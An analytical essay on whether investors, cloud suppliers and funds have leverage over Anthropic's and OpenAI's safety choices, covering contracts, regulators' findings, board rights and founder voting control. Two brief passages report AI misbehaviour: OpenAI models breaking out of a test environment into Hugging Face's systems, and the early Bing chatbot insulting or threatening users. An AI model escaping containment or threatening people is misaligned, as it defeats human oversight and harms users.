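Anthropic's suppliers have more say through their contracts to sell it computing power and lend it money. The main terms, as described by Zinner and two later accounts, are below. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the updated minimum for Google, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) shows how much financing was left after the listing.

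| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to buy or rent | Further financing | What unlocks it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion of cloud services by 2033 | Up to $10 billion | Revenue targets and conditions in other computing contracts |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion of cloud services by 2036 | Up to $15 billion | Milestones for computing capacity |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion of cloud services by 2033 | None reported | |
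| AMD | Chips, amount not stated | Up to $2.5 billion | Delivery and deployment of AMD's chips |
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion of equipment leases | Up to $42 billion | Rent due on the leased equipment |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion of capacity into 2029 | None reported | |

None of the milestones described in these accounts concerns safety. Anthropic gets Amazon's money in steps of $5 billion, and Google can defer its payments if Anthropic misses its revenue targets. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic blacked out the revenue figures and the units of capacity in the contracts it published, so we can't tell how hard the targets are to meet. But Anthropic has said it usually exceeded the revenue targets in the past.

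A milestone also limits the investor's discretion. Suppose Amazon's shareholders persuade it to demand outside safety tests before it pays the next $5 billion. If Anthropic has already reached the milestone, Amazon presumably has to pay whether or not Anthropic agrees to the tests. Amazon could have asked for the tests in April 2026, when it signed the contract.

Anthropic could probably afford to turn the money down anyway. It had about $131 billion on hand before the listing, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. The three sources of conditional cash add up to $27.5 billion:

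$27.5 billion ÷ ($131 billion + $117 billion) = 11%

This sum excludes Broadcom's $42 billion because Anthropic can only use it to cover rent. To do so, Anthropic gives Broadcom notes (promises to pay later) at 9% interest. The rate rises to 13% for notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". On $10 billion of notes, the difference would be $400 million a year, so Anthropic has a good financial reason to honor that contract.

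Computing capacity is harder to replace than cash. Anthropic must make minimum payments to the three cloud companies even if it uses less capacity, and it can leave early only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the problem. It can also cancel any part of the Microsoft deal that covers capacity Microsoft never delivers. The contracts bind Anthropic to its suppliers for years, but they also limit what the suppliers can threaten, since a cloud company that withheld promised capacity to force a change in safety policy could breach its contract.

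SpaceX is the listed supplier best placed to threaten Anthropic. It owns xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, so its investors would gain if xAI overtook Anthropic. From December 2026, SpaceX expects to be supplying Anthropic with about $3.1 billion of capacity a month. That is $9.3 billion a quarter, equal to 55% of the $16.8 billion in revenue that Mowshowitz gives for Anthropic's third quarter. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after fixed periods that end in January and March 2027.

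Cloud companies also help sell Anthropic's models. Their marketplaces brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The marketplaces bill customers and pass the money on to Anthropic after taking a fee. If a partner stopped offering a model, Anthropic's sales would suffer right away.

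### Nvidia's stakes

Nvidia sells the chips that most labs train on, and it has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. In November 2025, Nvidia promised to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft promised up to $5 billion. The shares Nvidia bought during Anthropic's listing were also non-voting. Nvidia mostly supplies Anthropic through cloud companies. Up to about $206 billion of Anthropic's capacity deals rely on Nvidia's chips, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026).

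At OpenAI, Nvidia first planned something much bigger. In September 2025, the companies signed a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed new data centers full of its chips. They never turned this into a final contract. In February 2026, Nvidia instead agreed to put $30 billion into OpenAI's funding round. At the round's $852 billion valuation, that would buy about 3.5% of the company:

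$30 billion ÷ $852 billion = 3.5%

The true figure is probably a little lower. The same method gives Amazon a 5.9% stake in OpenAI for its $50 billion investment, but Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* cites a Financial Times report that puts the stake at roughly 5%.

A stake that small gives Nvidia little power as an owner. But Nvidia decides who gets its newest chips first, and a lab that had to wait six months for them could fall behind its competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to become less dependent on Nvidia. Anthropic also uses chips from Amazon, Google and AMD, and OpenAI has made deals with AMD and Broadcom. Nvidia earns more when labs train larger models, so it would be an odd company for shareholders to work through if they want labs to slow down.

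### What regulators found in the contracts

Competition regulators have read contracts that shareholders can't see. In January 2024, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to hand over information about their partnerships, and its staff published their findings a year later. The staff removed confidential details and often wrote "at least one partnership" instead of naming the companies, so readers can't always tell which company had which right.

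At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the lab, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Partners used these rights to different degrees. A right to be consulted would help a shareholder who wanted Amazon or Google to raise a safety concern, because the lab would at least have to listen. But the staff called this right only a "potential" way to influence a lab, and the public version of their report doesn't show a partner changing a lab's decision.

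Other terms could affect how a lab releases its models. One lab effectively had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good as those on its own service, so it couldn't launch a new model on its own service first. The partner presumably wanted this term to protect its sales, but it would make a cautious release harder. If the lab wanted to try out a risky model for a month on its own service, where its staff could watch for misuse, it would have to launch the model on the partner's cloud too or withhold it from everyone.

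The FTC's staff also found that partners learned a great deal about the labs. At least one cloud company saw weekly revenue trends, and one described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". At least one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. Engineers from some of the companies could work inside their partner's teams. This access might let a partner notice a safety problem long before shareholders do, but it mainly helped partners plan data centers and build competing products.

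Documents from one cloud company also show why it had a strong bargaining position. It expected to lose little if the lab ran out of money, because it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself. The FTC explained in a summary of the findings that the lab would have had a harder time, since moving to another cloud or kind of chip can be slow and much of its money was already committed.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had to answer a narrower legal question about three of these partnerships, which was whether it could review them as mergers. UK law allows this if one company gains at least "material influence" over another's commercial policy and the deal is large enough by sales or market share. Influence can come from shares, a board seat, or commercial and financial ties. The next level is de facto control, when one company in practice decides the other's policy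 without owning most of it. A move from influence to control counts as a new merger.

| Partnership | Date | Test that decided the case | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | UK sales above £70 million, or a combined 25% share of supply | Below both thresholds, so no review |
| Alphabet and Anthropic | November 2024 | Material influence | Google had not gained it, so no review |
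| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | A move from material influence to de facto control | Microsoft had influence but had not gained control, so no review |

Of the three results, only the decision on Alphabet suggests that the partner lacked power over its lab. The Amazon case ended because Anthropic was still too small in Britain, so it isn't evidence for or against Amazon's influence. In the Microsoft case, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy since 2019. This is the best official support for the second premise, at least as it applied to Microsoft before 2026. But the finding was limited to commercial policy, and a company might be able to shape a lab's prices and products without having any say over its safety tests.

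OpenAI has become much less dependent on Microsoft since that decision. Anthropic is far larger than in 2024, but in some respects it has become more dependent on its investors, with whom it has signed contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The CMA might not reach the same conclusions today.

### The firing and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 and told Microsoft only shortly before the announcement. Microsoft had promised OpenAI $13 billion but had no vote and no seat on the board.

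Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, took part in talks over the weekend about bringing Altman back to OpenAI. When the talks failed, he announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Their letter said that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone.

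Other investors were also pressing the board. Thrive Capital, a venture firm, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's firing put the deal at risk. Reuters reported that some investors were looking into whether they could sue. Altman returned four days after the firing, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

Microsoft very likely influenced OpenAI in this case, in the sense that the outcome would probably have been different if it had stayed out. But it needed the employees' support, because its job offer would have meant little to OpenAI's board if only a dozen people had wanted to accept. The employees' threat to leave was more credible because a company with enough computers to continue their work had offered to hire them. They also had their own reasons to want Altman back, including the share sale.

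Nadella made Microsoft's other advantage clear in an interview that week. If OpenAI disappeared, he said, Microsoft had the rights to continue the work itself: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". In Hirschman's terms, Microsoft's voice carried weight because it could afford to exit. (Microsoft had reportedly paid out only part of its money by then, and much of the investment was in cloud computing, which it could in principle have stopped supplying.)

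Microsoft's shareholders didn't have to ask for any of this, because they and the company both wanted the people who built Microsoft's most important AI models to keep building them. The shares fell by almost 2% on the day OpenAI fired Altman and closed at a record high the following Monday, after Nadella said he was hiring him.

An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about safety, had led the board to act, as Stokel-Walker recounts. Still, the directors had a duty to put OpenAI's mission ahead of investors' returns, and they couldn't uphold their most important decision. A future board that wants to remove a chief executive over safety would have to expect similar resistance.

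### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In early 2026, the US Defense Department wanted to be able to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk.

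Hegseth also said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military, so his statement, read literally, would have cut Anthropic off from most of its computing capacity. The formal designation was narrower, but the government had still tried to put pressure on Anthropic through its listed partners, whether or not those partners agreed.

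Reuters reported in March 2026 that some of Anthropic's investors were pushing the company to calm the dispute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had discussed the matter with Andy Jassy of Amazon, and the venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq had been in touch with Anthropic's executives. Some investors also approached people they knew in the Trump administration. This is evidence of pressure to reach a settlement, but not that Amazon asked Anthropic to give up either limit. Jassy may just have wanted to know what would happen to Amazon's business with the company.

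At least one listed partner, Microsoft, publicly defended Anthropic's safety limits against one of Microsoft's own largest customers. It filed a brief that supported Anthropic's request for a court to block the designation, and argued that AI should not be used for mass surveillance at home or to start a war without human control. Microsoft also had an obvious business interest, because it sells Anthropic's models inside its own products and would have had to remove them from work for the military.

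Anthropic kept its limits and sued. A federal court ruled in August that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, although Axios was still reporting litigation over the dispute in October. The investors who wanted a quick settlement didn't get one. They had little leverage, because Anthropic's largest outside shareholders had no votes and the company had just raised a great deal of money. The founders also seem to have cared more about the limits than about the contract, which was worth up to $200 million, a tiny fraction of the company's revenue.

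### Has a partner used its power for safety?

There doesn't seem to be a public case in which a listed partner withheld money, computing capacity or consent until a lab made a model safer. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because partners talk to labs in private and one could have used its contractual rights this way without anybody outside hearing about it. Zinner makes a similar point about Anthropic's suppliers, whose contractual rights don't show that they have used them to pressure the company.

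Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve major models before release. This looks like the mechanism a worried shareholder would want, since each company could in principle stop the other from releasing something dangerous. In 2024, Kevin Roose of the New York Times reported an allegation that Microsoft, the listed partner, had itself bypassed the board by testing an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed that the test had taken place.

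Something similar happened when Microsoft added the model to Bing for the general public in early 2023. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI had warned Microsoft against moving too fast because the model might give inaccurate or bizarre answers. Microsoft went ahead, and within days users were publishing conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them. These two cases give shareholders reason to doubt that a large, established company will be more careful than the lab it invests in.

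The concerns Jassy raised about one of Anthropic's models before the government's June 2026 order might be a better example. But to tell whether he used leverage, rather than only raising concerns, we would need to know whether he asked Anthropic to change the model, what he said would happen if it didn't, and whether Anthropic did anything differently as a result.

### Why a partner might not want to press

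Anthropic's prospectus says that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", as EconoTimes quotes it. Each of these roles gives a partner a different reason to leave safety alone:

- As an investor, it gains when the lab grows and other people pay more for its shares.
- As a supplier, it sells more computing when the lab trains more models.
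- As a customer, it wants the newest model in its own products as early as possible.
- As a competitor, it would look suspicious if it asked the lab to slow down.

A supplier also has to think about its other customers. If Amazon cut off a lab over a disagreement about safety tests, every other company that rents its computers would wonder whether it could be next. Microsoft can also deal with its worries about OpenAI by relying on it less. It has invested in Anthropic and Mistral and released seven models of its own in June 2026, as 陆 reports. This protects Microsoft's shareholders if something goes wrong at OpenAI, but it doesn't make OpenAI's models safer.

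A partner's roles can also give it reasons to want the lab to be safe and secure. A customer that puts a lab's model into its office software will get the complaints if the model leaks documents, so it has a strong interest in security. An investor with $100 billion in a lab doesn't want an accident to destroy the lab. These interests cover only harms that would also hurt the partner, but there are quite a lot of those.

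Competition law gives partners another reason to hold back. Suppose Google asks Anthropic to delay a powerful model for three months so outsiders can test it. Google sells a competing model, Gemini, and would gain customers during the delay. Even if Google's only motive were safety, a regulator could see the request as one competitor persuading another to keep a product off the market. US law also limits when one person can be a director of two competing companies. Reid Hoffman, who had sat on Microsoft's and OpenAI's boards at the same time for more than three years, left OpenAI's in March 2023 to avoid potential conflicts of interest.

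Having little power over a lab can help a partner avoid scrutiny from regulators. Microsoft's observer seat apparently attracted more of their attention than it was worth. In late 2024, the US Justice Department proposed that a court make Google sell its stakes in AI companies as part of the case over its search monopoly. The department dropped the idea in March 2025, after Anthropic objected. A partner that gave a lab orders would find it harder to describe itself as a passive investor.

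Competition law isn't a complete excuse, however, because a company can normally decide what it puts in its own products and what it requires of its suppliers. Microsoft can refuse to use an OpenAI model in Office until the model passes a security test, and Amazon can set safety standards for the models it offers to cloud customers. Such demands are routine in purchasing and are probably the safest for shareholders to ask a partner to make.

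They could also be expensive for a lab to ignore. Cloud marketplaces bring in 44% of Anthropic's revenue. The split between Amazon, Google and Microsoft isn't public, but if we assume one of them brings in a third of that revenue, it accounts for about 15% of Anthropic's total, or $2.5 billion a quarter at the third-quarter rate. However, Anthropic's models are on all three of these clouds, the largest, so if Amazon refused a new model that Google and Microsoft accepted, many of Amazon's customers could get it from one of them. The three companies would have far more power if they agreed to refuse it together, but their antitrust lawyers would tell them to avoid such an agreement between competitors.

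## What investors get in private funding rounds

Savers can also have money in a private lab through investment funds, some of which buy shares in the lab's funding rounds. These funds own shares in the lab itself, rather than in a listed partner such as Microsoft or Amazon, and can negotiate terms before they invest. The terms they get depend mostly on how much the lab wants their money.

### How savers' money gets in

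Mutual funds and exchange-traded funds (ETFs) are open to almost anyone. They have to let investors withdraw their money on short notice, so US rules allow them to keep at most 15% of their assets in investments they can't sell quickly, such as shares in a private lab. Pension funds and sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's money, don't face daily withdrawals and can invest far more in such shares.

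Shares in closed-end funds and British investment trusts trade on an exchange, so a saver who wants to leave sells to another saver, and the fund doesn't have to sell any of its holdings. Scottish Mortgage, a trust listed in London, had SpaceX as its largest holding in June 2026, according to *‘Novel and extreme’* (Grice, 2026), so its shareholders gained an indirect stake in xAI when SpaceX bought the lab. Any of these funds can also invest through a special purpose vehicle. One closed-end fund holds about $134 million of Anthropic this way, or 18% of the fund's assets, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

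| Route | Lab | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mutual funds | OpenAI | Fidelity joined the $6.6 billion round of October 2024 |
| Mutual funds | Anthropic | Fidelity and T. Rowe Price joined the $13 billion round of September 2025 |
| Pension fund | Anthropic | Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan joined the same round |
| Sovereign fund | Anthropic | Singapore's GIC and the investment firm Coatue led the $30 billion round of February 2026 |
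| Sovereign fund | xAI | The Qatar Investment Authority joined the $20 billion round of January 2026 |
| Investment trust | xAI | Scottish Mortgage, through SpaceX, since February 2026 |
| ETF | Anthropic | A KraneShares AI fund bought a small stake in 2025 |
| Closed-end fund | Anthropic | $134 million through a special purpose vehicle |

The amounts for the rounds are totals from all investors. Even a very large fund usually ends up with a tiny part of a lab. Suppose a $100 billion mutual fund had put 1% of its assets into Anthropic in May 2026, when the lab was worth $965 billion:

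$1 billion ÷ $965 billion = 0.1%

An investor of that size rarely negotiates the terms. Lead investors do that, and the others mostly accept what they agree. Four private investment firms, Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital, led Anthropic's May round, and the law firm Gunderson Dettmer represented them (Gunderson Dettmer, 2026).

### The rights that come with preferred stock

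Investors in private rounds normally buy preferred stock, which pays out before ordinary shares if the company is sold or closes. The other rights are in the company's charter and in contracts with the investors. In the US, lawyers often start from model documents by the National Venture Capital Association, such as the model investors' rights agreement that NVCA (2025) published in October 2025. The usual rights are:

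| Right | What the investor gets | Could it bear on safety? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | Regular accounts, a budget and sometimes a right to inspect the company | A little, if the investor negotiates for more than financial information |
| Pro-rata purchase | The chance to buy enough of the next round to keep its percentage | Hardly |
| Board election | A vote, with other preferred holders, on one or more directors | Yes, because directors can see safety reports and question managers |
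| Protective provisions | A say over certain steps, which need the consent of a majority of preferred holders | Possibly, but they are mostly about money |
| Registration | Help with selling its shares to the public after a listing | No |
| Transfer limits | Nothing: the company can block a sale or buy the shares first | Only by making it harder to leave |

Protective provisions give investors a veto over certain company actions, usually selling the company, issuing shares that rank above the investors' own, and changing the investors' rights. A worried investor usually couldn't use these vetoes to block a dangerous model, because a lab could release one without taking any of these actions.

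Some contracts also list decisions that need the approval of the director elected by the preferred holders. Common examples are entering a new line of business and licensing important technology outside the ordinary course of business. An investor could ask a lab to add "releasing a model that has failed the company's own safety tests". This would add only one item to the list, but it would give one investor's director a veto over some releases of the lab's main product. That director would also owe duties to the company and all its shareholders, so they couldn't simply follow the investor's orders.

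An information right would be easier to get. A lab that already writes up its security incidents for its board could send investors a summary with almost no extra work. Investors would usually have to keep the summary confidential, so they could use it to question managers or decide whether to invest again, but not to warn the public.

Foreign investors have a particular reason to avoid technical information. The NVCA's model agreement defines a group of rights that can bring a foreign investment under US national security review, including access to important non-public technical information and a board seat or observer's place. A sovereign fund that wants a quick and simple purchase has good reason to do without these rights. As a result, some of the wealthiest and most patient investors may know the least about whether a lab's models are safe.

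### What a saver loses along the way

The closed-end fund has 18% of its assets in Anthropic, so an investor with $1,000 in the fund has about $180 invested in the lab, but only indirectly, through the fund and the special purpose vehicle. The investor can vote on the fund's directors.

The rights in the table belong to the lab's registered shareholders, which here means the vehicle. Its manager casts any votes the shares carry and decides whether to use the right to buy more. Companies often give information rights only to holders above a certain size. A vehicle can qualify when none of its investors would on their own, but a confidentiality agreement may stop its manager from sharing the information with them. A saver who wants Anthropic to hear a complaint would have to persuade the fund's manager, who would then have to persuade the vehicle's manager. A Microsoft shareholder who wants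 to influence OpenAI has the same problem, though the company in between is better known.

A mutual fund that invests directly in a lab keeps more influence, because it has its own contract with the lab and its manager can call the lab's finance chief. But people who save through the fund still have no say in what the manager asks for, and the manager might have hundreds of other companies to think about.

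Labs can also refuse to recognize a vehicle's purchase. In August 2025, OpenAI warned investors about firms offering access to its shares through special purpose vehicles and other routes. It said it would not recognize a transfer made without its written consent, and that such a transfer would have no economic value to the buyer. People who invested through a vehicle without that consent could therefore have neither influence over OpenAI nor financial exposure to it.

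Savers who want to invest in a lab don't necessarily provide it with money. Destiny Tech100, a closed-end fund that holds private technology companies, listed in New York in March 2024. Within two weeks its shares had traded above $100, although its assets had been worth only about $5 a share at the end of 2023. Buyers at that price paid about twenty times the year-end value of the assets, and their money went to the shareholders who sold to them.

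### What OpenAI's investors can vote on

OpenAI's investors can't elect any of its directors, however much they invest. Since the restructuring of October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation has appointed every director through its Class N stock, which only it holds. (Anthropic also has Class N stock, but it carries no votes.) Delaware's attorney general made the Foundation's control a condition of not objecting to the restructuring, according to Delaware News (2025).

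Investors can remove a director, though only with a lot of agreement. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group that campaigned against the original plan, explains that shareholders can do this by a two-thirds vote. Holders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation also had 26% of the ordinary equity at the restructuring. If votes match those stakes and the Foundation opposes a removal, the share of the remaining votes that the others need is:

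66.7% ÷ 74% = 90%

Microsoft had about 27% at the time, so on the same assumption nobody could have removed a director if Microsoft and the Foundation both opposed it. If a removal succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

*Not For Private Gain* warns that investors could use this power against directors they think care too much about the mission. The concern is reasonable because OpenAI's investors are more likely to agree to push for higher returns than for more caution. But with a 90% threshold, they would have to be unusually united to use the power for either purpose.

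The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI lists the other steps that need the Foundation's written approval:

- selling the company or its material assets
- changing the mission in the charter
- changing the corporate governance guidelines
- issuing more Class N stock
- creating shares that can vote on the election of directors, with an exception for one existing class
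- changing the charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder

Because of the fifth item, OpenAI's managers would need the Foundation's consent to offer a fund a vote on directors in return for a large investment in the next round. Other holders probably still vote on some of the matters in the list, such as a merger, because Delaware law normally requires it. They can reject a deal the Foundation wants, but can't force one through without its consent.

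### The conditions on safety

Both attorneys general also required OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation can consider shareholders' interests in those decisions too.

This should help a director who wants to delay a model while investors complain about the cost. But it also takes away what is usually an investor's best argument for safety, that an accident would be expensive. If a universal owner told OpenAI's board that a rushed release could damage the owner's other investments, the directors wouldn't be allowed to act on that reason. The owner would have to argue that the release was bad for humanity, as anyone else could.

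No standard investor right in the table guarantees a meeting about safety. At OpenAI, by contrast, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, and can attend all the company's board meetings. OpenAI's senior executives must be available to meet with California's attorney general every quarter, and the company must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or a change of mission.

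Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for information had caused other delays. He said the committee met no resistance. The group couldn't find out which models these were or why the committee wanted to wait.

There are also reasons to doubt that the Foundation watches the company closely. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. It isn't publicly known whether the committee had heard about earlier warning signs. Not For Private Gain found no evidence that the Foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the two boards share almost all their members. Kolter is the only director who serves just the Foundation. OpenAI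 had until late October 2026 to add a second, but hadn't named one by September.

The Foundation also has its own financial interest. Besides its stake, it holds a warrant that gives it more shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain argues that this could bias the Foundation toward speed.

### Anthropic's board before the listing

Before it went public, Anthropic gave its investors slightly more. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, described the board as it stood on 7 October:

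| Who elected them | Seats | Directors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common shareholders | 2 | Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei |
| Preferred shareholders with votes | 1 | Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one empty seat |

The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and their job is to help hold the company to its public-benefit purpose. But one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since May. If its three directors had disagreed with the other three, Dario Amodei would have decided the matter, because the chief executive breaks ties. Razavi, who held the investors' only seat, could have given the trust's directors a 4–2 majority by joining them. So that seat could have mattered a good deal in a close decision, although nothing public suggests that it did.

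Earlier versions of the charter gave the investors' director more power. For certain matters, either that director or 61% of the board had to approve. On a board of seven, 61% means five votes:

61% × 7 = 4.3

A separate agreement, unpublished at the time, listed those matters, so outsiders couldn't tell whether any concerned safety. By October 2026 the charter no longer contained the rule, but it still gave the director a say over some new issues of stock, such as employee option plans. If the director didn't approve an issue, other investors got protection against dilution.

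loops asked Anthropic to publish the agreements about the trust and about voting. Nineteen days later it published a set of them with its registration statement, including the investors' rights agreement, a stockholders' agreement and the trust's own agreement, as Rijo lists. Savers whose funds had owned Anthropic for years could finally read what their funds had signed, a few weeks before the lab stopped being private.

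Anthropic's shareholders also had the power, at least in principle, to weaken the trust that is supposed to restrain the company, which was the most they could have done together. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* examined the thresholds in a 2024 reading of the charter. loops found no such override in the 2026 charter and assumed that it was in the trust agreement.

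### What mutual funds get from other start-ups

There is good research on whether funds that manage savers' money make demanding owners of private companies. Chernenko, Lerner and Zeng (2021), in *Mutual Funds as Venture Capitalists?*, studied mutual funds' investments in private companies that had raised venture capital. They used the companies' charters, which set out the rights of each class of preferred stock, and compared funding rounds that included mutual funds with rounds that didn't. An early version covered 99 "unicorns", private start-ups worth at least $1 billion, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison & Foerster's *Mutual Funds As Venture Capitalists?*

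Mutual funds were much less involved than venture capital firms. Chernenko, Lerner and Zeng (2017) found in the first version of their paper that mutual funds had weaker rights to the companies' cash and were especially rare on boards. But they had stronger redemption rights, which let an investor make the company buy back its shares. In the published version, rounds with mutual funds also had stronger IPO-related rights.

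The proposed explanation is that a mutual fund may have to pay its own investors at any time, so it cares more about being able to sell its stake than about running the company. Consistent with this, funds with more stable money were more likely to invest in private companies. But these results are correlations, and mutual funds tend to join late rounds of large companies, whose founders might have kept investors off the board anyway.

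Sungjoung Kwon, Michelle Lowry and Yiming Qian found in *Mutual Fund Investments in Private Firms* (2020) that companies with mutual fund investors tend to stay private longer. A fund may therefore bargain for a way to exit through an IPO while its money helps the company delay one.

The companies in these studies were much smaller than a frontier lab, and most needed their investors more. A lab with more offers than it can accept can turn away demanding investors. When the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers, according to CNBC. The same year, OpenAI asked investors in its $6.6 billion round not to back five competitors, including Anthropic and xAI, Reuters reported. I therefore expect mutual funds to have even fewer board seats and weaker rights at the labs than at the companies studied.

 

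Investors can gain leverage over a lab that needs tens of billions of dollars, because few can supply that much. A mutual fund that owns 0.1% of the lab has no comparable leverage. In a July 2025 memo that Wired obtained, Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek money from Gulf states after all. He acknowledged that the hope of further investment could give those states some soft power over the company. Qatar's sovereign fund joined the funding round Anthropic (2025) announced that September.

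### The vote on founder control

In September 2026, Anthropic asked its shareholders to give Dario Amodei and his six co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). The aim was partly to insulate the co-founders from pressure by outside shareholders, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported. Anthropic needed its shareholders' approval, so private investors could refuse a change that would reduce the voting power of anyone who later bought shares on the stock market.

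The reports don't list who could vote. Under Delaware law, a change to the charter normally needs a majority of the voting shares, plus a separate majority of any class whose rights it would worsen. The voters would have included the founders, employees with voting shares, and the funds and venture firms with voting preferred stock. Amazon and Google held non-voting stock, so they would mostly have had no say. Delaware also lets shareholders approve a change by written consent, without a meeting, so they may never have had a chance to object in front of each other.

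The holders could have refused the founders' special share. Anthropic would then have had to list with the founders holding only the votes of their ordinary shares, or offer different terms, or wait. Suppose a fund had 2% of the votes before the change. Afterward it had:

2% × 49.9% = 1.0%

It also went from being a possible swing voter to being unable to affect the result of any vote on which the founders agreed.

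The shareholders evidently approved the plan, since Anthropic's registration statement of 26 October provided for a single founders' share with 50.1% of the votes, and the company listed with it in November. No vote count has been published, so a few funds may have objected. The plan would apply only while at least three of the seven co-founders kept a minimum number of shares, and it did not change the trust's board seats. The reports don't attribute either limit to outside investors.

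Investors had clear reasons to agree. A listing would let them sell, and delaying it over voting rights could have cost them a lot of money. Some may also have trusted the founders more than future shareholders. That is a respectable view for someone who cares about safety, because the new shareholders might well have used their votes to ask for faster growth. Still, the result is a discouraging sign of how well private investors protect the influence of the savers whose money they manage.

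### Codes of conduct and safety terms

Investors have promised to practice stewardship of their private holdings as well as their listed ones. The UK Stewardship Code, a voluntary standard for asset managers and pension funds, has covered private equity and other unlisted assets since its 2020 version. Signatories report every year on what they have done, and a manager can meet the code by describing a few conversations. The Principles for Responsible Investment also publishes guidance for private equity and venture capital. Neither the code nor the guidance binds a lab.

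In November 2023 Responsible Innovation Labs, a nonprofit, published voluntary AI commitments for start-ups and their investors, and dozens of venture firms signed them. The commitments cover forecasting a product's risks, testing it and being open about how it works. An investor who signed can cite them as a reason to ask a lab about these practices, but they don't give the investor a right to an answer.

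A fund's contract with a lab could give the fund rights related to AI safety. Recent versions of the National Venture Capital Association's model agreement have included a promise by the company to put reasonable cybersecurity in place, which is about as close as the standard terms get to AI safety. Labs' agreements with investors are mostly confidential, so a fund could have negotiated stronger terms without outsiders knowing.

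The best-known case of a funder buying a say over safety involved a donor, Open Philanthropy. In 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a small nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected to gain more from its role in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance than from the money. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, $30 million would buy about 0.0035% of the company.

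Investors with much more money have since obtained terms about how OpenAI is governed, but those terms weren't meant to make the company more careful. In March 2025, SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion round that could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't finish its restructuring by the end of the year. OpenAI met the deadline.

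## Selling shares and withholding money

SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, could attach a condition to its money because OpenAI needed so much of it. People who own a few shares in a listed partner have no such bargaining power, but they can sell. This kind of exit can only reach a lab through prices, in four steps:

1. The partner's shares or bonds fall in price and stay down. Other investors mustn't see a bargain and buy until the price recovers.
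2. New money becomes more expensive for the partner, or its directors become more cautious. The partner has to need outside money, or its directors have to care about the share price.
3. The partner commits less to the lab. Its contracts have to allow this, and it has to cut the lab's money rather than, say, its own dividend.
4. The lab slows down. It has to be unable to get the money elsewhere on similar terms.

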